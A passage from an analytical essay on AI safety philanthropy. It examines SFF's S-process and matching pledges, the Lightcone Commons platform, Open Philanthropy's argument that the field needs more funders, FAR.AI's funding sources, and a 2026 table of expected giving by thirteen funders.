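| Fairness | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean | none | $3.58 million | none | $10.40 million |
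| Total | $10–20 million | $34.33 million | $14–28 million | $63.13 million |

The second funder doesn't explain the whole gap in 2026, because Tallinn's share alone was above the top of the estimate. The Freedom Track's result was nearly eight times the top of its estimate. However, a track's name is a poor guide to what its evaluators support. In 2025, Freedom Track evaluators directed $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all evaluators combined. More than half of the money in the round went to applications that targeted neither freedom nor fairness.

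These estimates matter to other donors, who have to predict what SFF will do. A donor who relied on the 2026 estimate that spring would have been wrong by at least $35 million, and might have given to organisations that SFF was about to fund generously.

Tallinn gave almost exactly as much in the 2026 main round as in 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz. Tallinn might have given more if Moskovitz hadn't joined. Moskovitz already gave to the field through Coefficient Giving, but people outside its staff now recommended where some of his money should go. Critics of the field's reliance on one group of grantmakers had reason to welcome this change, even if it added nothing to his total giving.

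### Complaints about the 2026 round

An evaluator who had taken part in four SFF rounds described the latest one in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). SFF expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours, and more than 200 applications remained after an initial filter, which left about nine minutes for each if the evaluator did nothing but read. This evaluator spent considerably longer than 30 hours, still felt short of time, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

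The same evaluator thought the opportunities were much better than before and would happily have seen "vastly more money" go to the chosen projects. Coming from someone who had read many applications, this is useful evidence that the field wasn't crowded in the sense of having few good projects left. It is still one person's opinion, and the S-process can't easily confirm it because the numbers on the curves have no fixed unit, so a bar of 4 in one year can't be compared with a bar of 4 in the next. To track its bar over time, SFF would need evaluators to rate some of the previous year's grants alongside the new ones, as Open Philanthropy's staff did in 2023.

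Another 2026 evaluator was harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal*, calling the process slow and unpleasant for both applicants and evaluators. Applications closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. The evaluator still thought the grants were moderately good and probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. If that guess is right, better procedures could be worth nearly as much as another donor as large as Dustin Moskovitz.

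SFF accepted some of the criticism. Ethan Ashkie runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that operates the process. In September he wrote that it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators," and "delays in grant decisions". He also said the company had not facilitated some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. It doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

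For disputed cases, the company set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It had to correct earlier messages suggesting that the panel could approve or veto grants. In October, SFF also withdrew its recommendation for one researcher because of his public statements. Evaluators can't outvote a project's supporter, so the organisers were using checks outside the software to compensate. These checks may prevent a harmful grant, but they also weaken the main promise to applicants, that one convinced evaluator is enough.

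### Speculation grants and matching pledges

SFF gives about 40 people, called Speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. They can approve grants at any time, so that an organisation that might run out of money in June doesn't have to wait until September. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started.

A speculation grant works mostly as an advance. If a Speculator gives a group $30,000 and the evaluators later recommend $100,000, the group receives another $70,000. If the evaluators recommend only $10,000, the group still keeps the $30,000. In 2025, seven organisations in the published list had received more from Speculators than the evaluators later recommended. The excess totalled $590,000, compared with $6.15 million in advances that fell within the recommendations.

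Speculators also largely control which applications get into the round. A speculation grant guarantees that the evaluators will consider an application, and SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can add others, but then they have to assess those applications themselves. This makes it harder for an unusual project with no supporter among the 40 Speculators to reach an evaluator who would have favored it.

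In 2025, SFF also began making some of its recommendations as *matching pledges*, in which Tallinn promises to match outside donations to an organisation at an agreed rate, up to a limit. SFF hopes this will encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on SFF. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the 2025 total, or 28%, and organisations receive that money only if they raise the outside donations to be matched.

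A matching pledge reverses the effect of the outside gift in the worked example. Suppose SFF gives A $300,000 in cash and pledges to match up to $300,000 in outside donations one to one. A ends up with $900,000 if it raises $300,000 from outsiders, but only $300,000 if it raises nothing, even though the evaluator thought a grant of $600,000 was right.

Applicants who accepted a pledge also got a higher score, because the software counted the benefit of the outside money they would have to raise. That is fair only if the pledge causes the outside donations. If an applicant's regular donors were going to give $250,000 anyway, a $300,000 pledge brings in only $50,000 of new outside money, but the applicant gets credit for the full $300,000. The evaluators could correct for this if they knew the applicant's donors well, but the applicant has no reason to volunteer the information.

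### Lightcone Commons

Habryka, who helped design the S-process, explains in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he came to think SFF's management was too cautious and had too many opinions about which grants to allow. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes the separate platform he launched in July 2026, which uses the same basic method but is open to any funder who seriously expects to give at least $50,000 in the coming round. Funders can follow evaluators, bring their own, or choose organisations directly.

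When several funders want to support the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $66,667 of the first $100,000, and the smaller funder pays the other $33,333 plus all of the next $50,000. Neither can save money by waiting for the other to give first.

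Donors can still save money by misstating their preferences. If Alice and Bob, the two donors with a shared favourite charity, are both honest, each pays half of its budget. If Alice claims to prefer her second choice, her money goes there and Bob pays the shared favourite's whole budget. The platform's main protection is that participants can normally see each other's rankings, so they may notice if Alice suddenly loses interest in a charity she has praised for years. This probably works among a dozen people who know each other, but it would be weaker with hundreds of new donors who have no reputation to lose.

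Habryka also changed several of SFF's rules.

| | SFF's main round, 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Early grant needed for guaranteed consideration | yes | no |
| Applications each evaluator must look at | all, at least briefly | any they choose |
| Matching pledges | higher score | no special treatment |
| Disputed grants | organisers may decline to facilitate them | no funder or evaluator can block another's grant |
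| Frequency | one main round a year | every three months at first, with monthly rounds planned |

Letting evaluators specialise should ease the shortage of time that SFF's evaluators complained about. The rule that funders can't block each other's grants is riskier. If nine funders think a project would do harm and the tenth pays for it, the platform will still process the grant unless Habryka uses his right to refuse to handle the payment.

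Tallinn offered the first round $10 million on condition that others gave the same amount, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Habryka expected $15 million to $25 million in all. By 1 November the platform's website showed a forecast of about $45 million, according to Manifund, but the platform had not published a list of grants. It is too early to say whether the new rules produced better decisions than SFF's.

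### What the curves leave out

The S-process is good at preventing duplicate funding of a single organisation. If two evaluators rate organisation A highly, the software counts the money from one before it spends the other's, so A doesn't get its budget twice. But evaluators draw a separate curve for each application. If A and B plan nearly the same study, funding A's makes B's much less useful, and the software won't account for this unless someone lowers B's curve by hand.

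The method also assumes that each dollar does less good than the one before, so it would pass over a new group whose first dollars only cover start-up costs. An evaluator can avoid this by spreading the value of the whole grant over its early dollars, but the software might then give the group too little to start work.

The results also depend on the accuracy of the numbers people enter, and the software doesn't distinguish careful estimates from hasty ones. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator reconsiders and decides that B's first dollar is worth 8 instead of 6, with the value reaching zero at $800,000. B's grant then rises from $200,000 to $300,000. Few evaluators could say with confidence whether a research group deserves a 6 or an 8, especially after nine minutes with its application. The software does show where evaluators disagree, which helps a funder who reads their notes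 and asks why.

As in FLI's 2015 competition, some evaluators have ties to the applicants. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was one of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025. Nearly all of MIRI's $1,607,000 came from the Freedom Track, as one would expect if he took no part in judging his own employer. Still, the evaluators discussed applications with one another, and outsiders can't see what they said. In 2025, SFF also recommended grants for at least three of the four named members of its 2026 advisory panel: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. As panel members, they gave opinions on grants to groups that might compete with them for money.

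Lightcone Commons has similar ties. Habryka runs the platform and serves as one of its evaluators, and SFF recommended $1,311,000 for his organisation in 2025. Evaluators earn 2% of the money given on their advice, so a person who directs $3 million earns $60,000. The fee pays for many hours of careful reading. It also rewards evaluators for recommending what funders already like, but not for telling them that the field is getting crowded and they should give elsewhere.

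Neither system can coordinate donors who stay outside it, and donors who take part may also give through other channels. In 2026, Moskovitz gave through SFF, planned to give through Lightcone Commons, and supplied far more through Coefficient Giving. An organisation could apply to all three. A reader of Habryka's announcement pointed out that it would be odd if a grant from Coefficient counted as the outside money that unlocked a matching grant from Moskovitz on the platform. The software can divide money correctly only if someone enters what each applicant has already received and will probably receive soon. The applicant usually knows this best, but in the worked example, A would lose $150,000 by mentioning its outside gift before the round closed.

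## 2025: the largest funder argues that more donors are needed

In October 2025, the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, asked other people to give. It published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* a month before changing its name to Coefficient Giving. Jeremy Klemin, who edited its newsletter, said that Berger, by then chief executive, and Liz Givens, the director of partnerships, wrote the piece. Berger and Givens gave four reasons why a new donor could do unusually well in AI safety. They also claimed that the grants the organisation recommended to outsiders were typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant in the field.

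### Grants that Good Ventures won't make

Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and Good Ventures decided whether to fund them. The two mostly agreed, but Good Ventures sometimes passed over projects that Berger and Givens considered outstanding. They gave the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.

This reason largely removes the worry about displacement, because if the biggest funder has already turned a project down, it has no grant to cut when someone else pays. The project might still find another backer, since Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. But Open Philanthropy has told applicants that each of these donors gives far less than it does and usually wants to fund only a narrow subset of what it recommends, so many funding gaps probably remained.

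Outsiders can't tell from Open Philanthropy's public database how many projects other donors rescued, or which ones. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, explained that Open Philanthropy generally leaves out grants it advises for donors other than Good Ventures, because it doesn't want undue credit for them.

The opportunity may also be temporary. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also encouraged donors to give soon, but predicted that new funders, such as Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund, would cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years.

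### Who pays for policy work

Berger and Givens argued that the source of a policy group's money affects what it can achieve. A laboratory, by contrast, can buy the same computers with anyone's money. Among policy groups, right-of-centre ones benefit from funders who are recognisably right of centre, and those working on European policy benefit from European funders. An official in Brussels who learns that a report was funded with an American technology fortune may discount it, even if its figures are correct.

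Opponents can more easily dismiss twenty groups as one donor's project if that donor funds them all, and this mattered more by 2025 than it had a few years earlier. Berger wrote that an organised lobby against AI safety regulation had emerged in 2024, on a scale he hadn't predicted. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen described the opposition as well financed and said that safety work had to remain bipartisan.

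However, a new donor who follows Open Philanthropy's advice adds no new judgement about which groups to fund. A European group would gain a European funder, which might be what it needs in Brussels, but a journalist could find out that the same people in California had chosen the group.

### The implicit match

Many of Open Philanthropy's main grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Berger and Givens pointed out that such a limit works like a matching offer. If a group lets one funder supply at most half its budget, each dollar from other donors allows that funder to give another dollar. With a limit of 40%, each dollar from other donors allows the funder to give 67 cents, and with a limit of one third, 50 cents.

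Suppose a policy group could use $4 million well. Good Ventures is willing to fill whatever gap remains, but the group won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures.

| Other donors give | Good Ventures gives | Group's budget |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |
| $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $4.0 million |

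Until other donors have given $2 million, each dollar they give adds two dollars to the group's budget. After that, Good Ventures gives one dollar less for each dollar they give, so the budget stays the same. A donor therefore needs to know both the group's limit and how much it has already raised.

The unlocked dollar has an opportunity cost too, because Good Ventures would have spent it on something else. In the earlier displacement formula, a dollar-for-dollar match means that d is −1, so the good done per dollar given is 2a − b. If the group does 10 units of good per dollar and Good Ventures' next-best grant does 6, the donor's dollar does 14 units of good, a little over twice as much as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. If the group is only as good as that next-best grant, the donor's dollar does 6 units, the same as it would have without a match. A match therefore adds value only when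 the group does more good per dollar than Good Ventures' next-best grant.

The limit also has to be one the organization would actually keep to. A director who hopes to keep Good Ventures below half of the budget may still accept 70% if the alternative is laying off staff. Open Philanthropy also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches, which are clearer because both sides write down the terms.

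### FAR.AI's five funders

In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI announced the commitments it had received during 2025. It named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, SFF, the Georgetown centre CSET, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and the AI Safety Fund, which the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum supports. FAR.AI said that diversified funding would help it survive changes in the funding environment. It did not say how much each supporter had given, so the list does not show how diverse its budget is.

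Grant records suggest that Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of FAR.AI's 2025 total. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists $6,650,000 over two years, awarded in April. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of the funder's own record, lists another $28,675,000 over three years, awarded in September. The two grants total $35.3 million, which is more than the figure in FAR.AI's headline. If FAR.AI's total for the year was $40 million, Open Philanthropy supplied 88% of it. Its share would be less than half only if the total exceeded $70 million, which FAR.AI is unlikely to have described as "over $30 million".

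The two grants pay about $12.9 million a year if spread evenly over their terms. SFF recommended $919,000 in its 2025 round. The five also overlap in their funding. CSET had received about $102 million from Open Philanthropy by 2021, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, among the AI Safety Fund's backers.

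The smaller grants couldn't have paid for FAR.AI's plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, but they may have been useful as second opinions if the other funders assessed FAR.AI for themselves. FAR.AI evidently didn't apply a limit of one half to these commitments, so an outside gift of $1 million would not have allowed Good Ventures to give $1 million more.

Berger and Givens had said that policy work most needed varied funders, and FAR.AI does mostly technical research. But the September grant also paid for a new governance team, which planned to work with officials in Britain, the United States and the European Union. By Open Philanthropy's reasoning, that team would benefit from other funders.

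### Slow spending and AISTOF

Berger and Givens also argued that one dominant funder will miss things, as Open Philanthropy recently had. Earlier in the year, Berger had admitted that its technical grants, about $50 million in 2024, had grown too slowly. It had struggled to hire senior specialists, and its search for an outside candidate to run the programme had failed. It had also been disappointed by its earlier technical grants. It then took too long to recognise that better AI models had made safety research more productive, because researchers could now test for problems they had previously only predicted.

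Open Philanthropy caught up quickly. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Meanwhile, a much smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), had been making grants independently. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, started it in September 2023. It pools money from several donors and tries to act fast. An early profile, Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, puts the amount raised at more than $10 million. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* gives a later figure of more than $30 million, with over 150 grants committed. Through Manifund's platform alone, AISTOF has given $4.6 million to 46 projects, an average of about $100,000 each.

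One of Zhang's recommendations shows what a fund of this size can do. A researcher at an American university had been offered a short contract with the UK AI Safety Institute, on a team that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. The institute couldn't sponsor a visa for such a short job. A contact who had previously sent Zhang strong applicants referred the researcher to him. Zhang recommended a grant after two reference checks and some discussion.

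Berger and Givens wrote that they were glad AISTOF had been funding technical work before Open Philanthropy scaled up. They were right to be glad, but AISTOF was far too small to make up for Open Philanthropy's delay. It had raised, in total, less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy granted for technical work in 2025, and it spent some of that money on policy work.

The delay also complicates the article's wider argument. In 2024 Open Philanthropy had access to plenty of money, but it lacked staff who could find good technical grants and had misjudged what those grants might achieve. A new donor who relied on its recommendations would have had to wait for the same overstretched staff, but one who backed AISTOF, or hired a grantmaker with different contacts, could have funded research that Open Philanthropy was missing. Berger and Givens mentioned AISTOF and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy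 as independent alternatives, though they ended by inviting donors to contact Open Philanthropy.

### The comparison with climate philanthropy

The last of the four reasons was that AI safety received little money relative to the size of the risks. Berger and Givens compared it with climate philanthropy, which they put at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. They estimated that this was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024, but did not publish the AI safety figure. Dividing the climate range by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million.

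That looks high. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* includes a count of only $111.2 million for 2024, even though it includes $10 million of government money from the National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from an OpenAI grant programme. This count is probably too low, because Open Philanthropy's technical grants and SFF's grants, most of which went to AI, together came to about $87 million, excluding Open Philanthropy's spending on policy and training.

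As another check, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists about $554 million in funding for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving supplied $400 million, or 72%. The list may count some money twice, and it omits grants that were never made public. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient's technical grants rose by $111 million, Longview more than doubled its giving, an increase of at least $30 million, and SFF gave $6 million less. If every other funder gave the same in both years, the field received about $420 million in 2024. The actual total was probably lower, because other parts of Coefficient's AI work may have grown too.

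The years in the original comparison don't match either. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates climate philanthropy in 2024 at $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion.

| Estimate of AI safety funding in 2024 | Amount | Climate philanthropy in 2024 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint implied by Berger and Givens | $600 million | 20 to 31 |
| The bulletin's 2025 list, adjusted to 2024 | about $420 million | 28 to 44 |
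| Count in the overview | $111 million | 105 to 165 |

So Berger and Givens probably understated the gap, and it is hard to accuse them of choosing the figure to suit their case. But their choice of climate range did help their case, because it covers gifts from individuals as well as foundations, while counts of AI safety funding consist mostly of foundations and a few very rich donors. The range seems to come from ClimateWorks' *New report highlights five years of climate philanthropy trends* (2024). ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2024) puts foundation giving alone at $4.8 billion in 2023, only 8 times the $600 million midpoint.

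Whether the right multiple is 8 or 100, donors can learn little from it about what an additional dollar would achieve. The multiple depends on how each cause is defined, and it doesn't account for whether good projects lack funding. Climate philanthropy can also use far more money, because it has had decades to build organisations. Donors who already believe that AI is at least as dangerous as climate change will find the comparison striking, but it isn't evidence for that belief.

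### What "2 to 5 times" compares

Berger and Givens claimed that outside grants do 2 to 5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the weakest grants it still makes in the field. They attributed the difference to their four reasons taken together, so some of it may come from implicit matches. They gave no list of grants, method or worked example.

The claim is at least plausible. If Good Ventures were willing to fund any project, Coefficient could equalise the value of the last dollar here, as it tries to do elsewhere, and the best projects now outside Good Ventures' scope would soon be no better than its marginal grant. Good Ventures' restrictions and grantees' limits prevent this, so good projects can remain unfunded.

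This also means the multiple measures the gap between what each donor's next dollar can do, not how good AI safety is as a cause. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant does 6 units of good per dollar and an outside donor can fund a project that does 18, so the multiple is 3. If Good Ventures then grows richer and its marginal grant does only 4 units per dollar, the multiple rises to 4.5, although the outside project hasn't changed. If malaria nets do 20 units per dollar by the donor's values, nets are the better buy in both cases.

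New donors would probably do less good than the typical recommendation suggests. For example, there might be ten projects outside Good Ventures' scope, each costing $1 million, with multiples from 5 down to 2. If Open Philanthropy's existing donors have $6 million for such work, they will fund the best six. Open Philanthropy could honestly recommend the top project to a newcomer, but the existing donors would then fund the next six, so the newcomer's money would in effect pay for the seventh.

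The article's list of past successes has a similar limitation. It includes MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in the field. Open Philanthropy first funded MATS in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when the programme was a side project with no permanent full-time staff. In his 2026 letter, Berger called many of Coefficient's best grants "deeply inframarginal", meaning far better than the weakest grants it would accept. Such grants are good evidence that philanthropy can work in this field, but a donor who arrived in 2025 could no longer make them.

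### An adviser's interest in recruiting donors

A sceptic would point out that Open Philanthropy, which advised donors, had just told wealthy people that they needed advice. Givens's job was to find donors to partner with. Berger had called work with other donors a top priority for 2025, after they supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. During 2025, the partnerships team grew from 2 people to 10, and money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled to over $200 million across all causes. Every new donor who took its advice gave Open Philanthropy more influence over the field, even if Good Ventures' share of the funding fell.

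The article reads as more than salesmanship, because Berger and Givens publicly admitted they had been slow and named two rivals. Open Philanthropy also mostly left donors to make their own grants, whereas a group that mainly wanted control would have preferred to manage a single pooled fund. But people can sincerely believe a convenient estimate, and the same staff recommended and rated these projects.

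A blind comparison would be much better evidence. Open Philanthropy could mix 20 recent recommendations to outside donors with 20 of Good Ventures' marginal grants, remove the funders' names, and ask grantmakers at Longview and AISTOF to rate all 40. The ratings might still vary widely, as they did when GiveWell and Coefficient assessed each other's global health grants, whose effects are easier to measure. But if the two groups received similar ratings, donors should stop relying on the multiple.

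It would also help to know what happens to projects that donors decline. Open Philanthropy has recommended grants to dozens of donors, so it must have a record of such projects. A new donor's gift mainly frees other people's money if most of these projects got the money elsewhere within a year, but meets a real need if most of them shrank or closed. Open Philanthropy could publish the proportion that found other funding without naming any group. A donor considering $250,000 a year, the minimum in the article's invitation, could reasonably ask for that figure before giving anything.

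## 2026: new money arrives and donors disagree about where it is needed

A year after Berger and Givens asked for more donors to AI safety, several had arrived and most existing donors planned to give far more. Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 gives figures for 13 funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | statements by its staff |
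| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns part of OpenAI | none | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | a recruitment page, since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million | the upper limit on its website |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | not known | $100 million | a job advert |
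| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | its recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | a forecast on its website |
| AISTOF | about $15 million | $40 million | private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | almost none | $11 million | grants up to 1 November, scaled up to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, started by the German investor Jan Beckers | not known | about $10 million | €50 million promised over three to seven years |
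| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | gifts up to 1 November, scaled up to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Manifund's estimate |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 column. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would do less than a third as much good as a year earlier. Many people in the field still thought something was in short supply, but they disagreed about what.

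### Why the column is hard to add up

Some money is counted in two rows. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants. AISTOF gives partly through Manifund's platform, and the old Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if every dollar BlueDot granted came from Coefficient, these three overlaps would total about $16 million, less than 1% of the column's total.

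Differences in what each figure covers cause larger errors. Macroscopic's $100 million also pays for animal welfare and work on democracy. Manifund calculated Coefficient's 2025 figure by adding up the public grant lists of two funds, one of which seems to support work on other catastrophes too. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a total of $351 million for 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. It says the total covers technical safety, security and field-building, but doesn't mention policy. New grants also take time to appear on the public lists. In mid-October the lists showed $287 million for 2026, although Coefficient had committed $352 million in August alone.

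Large grants often cover several years. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Both grants presumably count in full towards the $1 billion, but if the money arrives evenly, together they will pay for about $58 million of work a year.

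Coefficient's overall giving suggests the same problem. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported in early September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes. The GiveWell commitment takes up half of that. The remaining $1 billion is too little to cover over $1 billion for AI safety, more than $150 million for biosecurity, and farm animal welfare. Either one figure counts payments and the other counts commitments, or the plans grew within days.

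Forecasts for the smaller funders also changed. The forecast for Lightcone Commons at least doubled, to about $50 million, then fell to $45 million. Longview now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Some donors had expected the Navigation Fund to fill many of the funding gaps. It once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money seems never to have arrived.

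The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large figures. In June, the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models but also biological and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people. By November, it had not published a list of these grants or a way to apply for one. Across all its programmes, it had approved over $750 million in agreements by late September and paid out nearly $200 million. If it paid the resilience grants at the same rate, it would have paid out about $35 million of the $130 million.

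The table also leaves out some company and government money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has pooled more than £27 million from backers that include OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with a little over $10 million, announced its latest grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down. In October 2026, the chip company Nvidia promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years. That is $50 million a year, but it can't be used to pay salaries.

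### A shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Manifund's staff counts show how much money each person would have to handle.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety | Giving per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 | $83 million |
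| AISTOF | $40 million | 1 | $40 million |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | $11 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 12 | $8 million |
| Manifund | $8 million | 2 | $4 million |

The counts are rough. Coefficient's includes a share of its operations staff, while the OpenAI Foundation's includes only people it has named publicly.

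In May 2026, a Coefficient manager told job applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer hire, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. If so, persuading one capable person to take the job would do more for the field than a gift of several million dollars. Coefficient's history gives this some support. When its technical team roughly tripled in size, its yearly grants grew at least as fast, and one of its grantmakers thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. But he was judging his own team's work, at a time when safety research was becoming more productive anyway.

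An evaluator who sometimes worked for SFF asked why, if this was true, he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He said that SFF hired people like him for a month or two, and they gave away millions. He argued that either this work was easy, in which case Coefficient could do it too, or SFF was doing it badly and should stop.

The Coefficient manager gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might want more of its income from other donors, its next project might fall below Coefficient's funding bar, it might have become able to use more money soon after its last grant, or it might be waiting for someone to review its renewal. Only the last two result from a shortage of staff at Coefficient. Hiring more grantmakers there would not provide the income an organisation wants from other donors, and another donor with a lower bar could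 fund the projects that Coefficient turns down.

He also pointed out that his team spent much of its time working out which organisations were missing and finding people to found them. This takes far longer than reading applications, so SFF's speed doesn't show that Coefficient could work as fast.

Funders can also save time without hiring anyone. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, staff approved $10 million for him to start an institute. Funders can offer prizes too, so that they have to judge a result instead of many proposals. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting mutual inspections between leading AI companies. Prize rules are much harder to write for research when nobody knows what a solution would look like.

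Hiring may also only move the shortage from one funder to another. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation recruited Michael Belinsky, who had led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Four months later, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor and had missed its summer deadline for announcing the results of two calls for proposals.

Coefficient could test its claim by publishing how many proposals its staff considered good enough to fund but had no time to investigate. If new staff cleared that backlog and independent reviewers rated the extra grants as highly as the earlier ones, the field was short of grantmakers. If the backlog was cleared and much of the budget was still unspent, the field would be short of good projects instead.

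### Asking grantees to plan bigger

A grantmaker can also move more money by making each grant larger. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to think about what they could do with much more money, such as spending more on computing power and paying higher salaries. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In September, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

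Coefficient argues that a group's existing plans are a poor guide to how much money it could use. Directors plan for the money they expect, so a field that has always had small budgets will produce small proposals, as many of FLI's applicants did in 2015. Coefficient also says that groups should start growing before the money it expects from other donors arrives, the same reason it gave for its surge in funding to GiveWell.

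Larger budgets don't necessarily produce more research. Suppose a group employs 40 researchers at $250,000 each, a total of $10 million. If its budget doubles, it can hire 40 more people at the same salary or pay the original 40 twice as much. Hiring adds 40 researchers to the field, unless they came from other safety groups. Raises only keep people who would otherwise have left, perhaps for an AI company. Computing power is easier to buy in quantity, but it helps only if researchers have good experiments to run.

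Epoch AI's grant of $68 million over three years, about $22.7 million a year, is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, so the yearly amount rose at least 2.7 times. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, so by this rough measure its costs aren't rising much faster than its size. But its output may not grow as much as its capacity, and other donors may be paying for part of the growth.

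Evidence for or against this position will come from grantees' payrolls and research. By 2028, grantees could report how many researchers they had added, where those people had worked before and how much average pay had risen. Reviewers who didn't know the grant sizes could then compare work from 2024 with work from 2027. If spending had tripled but the amount of good research had risen by only a fifth, donors should conclude that the grants mostly made the same work more expensive.

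Coefficient expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets. This leaves good proposals for other funders to support.

### Small and new projects

In 2026, a new initiative called grantmaking.ai, housed under Manifund, offered $1 million from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or about 6%. Reviewers had endorsed 91. If all 33 winners were among those, 58 endorsed projects received no grant. At the average grant of $30,303, funding those 58 would have cost about $1.8 million, or 0.1% of what the 13 funders expected to give that year.

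Small projects can miss out mainly because a researcher whom no grantmaker has heard of can apply for only a small part of the field's money. None of the five funders that expect to give $100 million or more takes general applications, although Coefficient has open calls for particular kinds of work. The six funders in the table that do take them expect to give about $142 million in all, or 8% of the total.

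The Long-Term Future Fund, a traditional source of small grants, also shrank. It used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, worth about $5 million to $6 million in total. In 2025 it recorded 20, worth $1.2 million, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed being inside a larger institution, which made it difficult to fund individuals, companies and projects close to politics.

BlueDot filled much of this gap. By November it had made 1,181 "rapid grants", averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people changing careers, though some of this money went to biosecurity. BlueDot takes five days on average to decide on a rapid grant. In the second half of October it made about six a day, which left little time to examine each one. A brief review may be sensible for a $3,000 grant, since a careful investigation could cost more than the grant.

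Some of the 58 endorsed projects may have found a funder through Lightcone Commons, which imports applications from grantmaking.ai. An endorsement from a reviewer who has no money to give is also a smaller commitment than a decision to fund.

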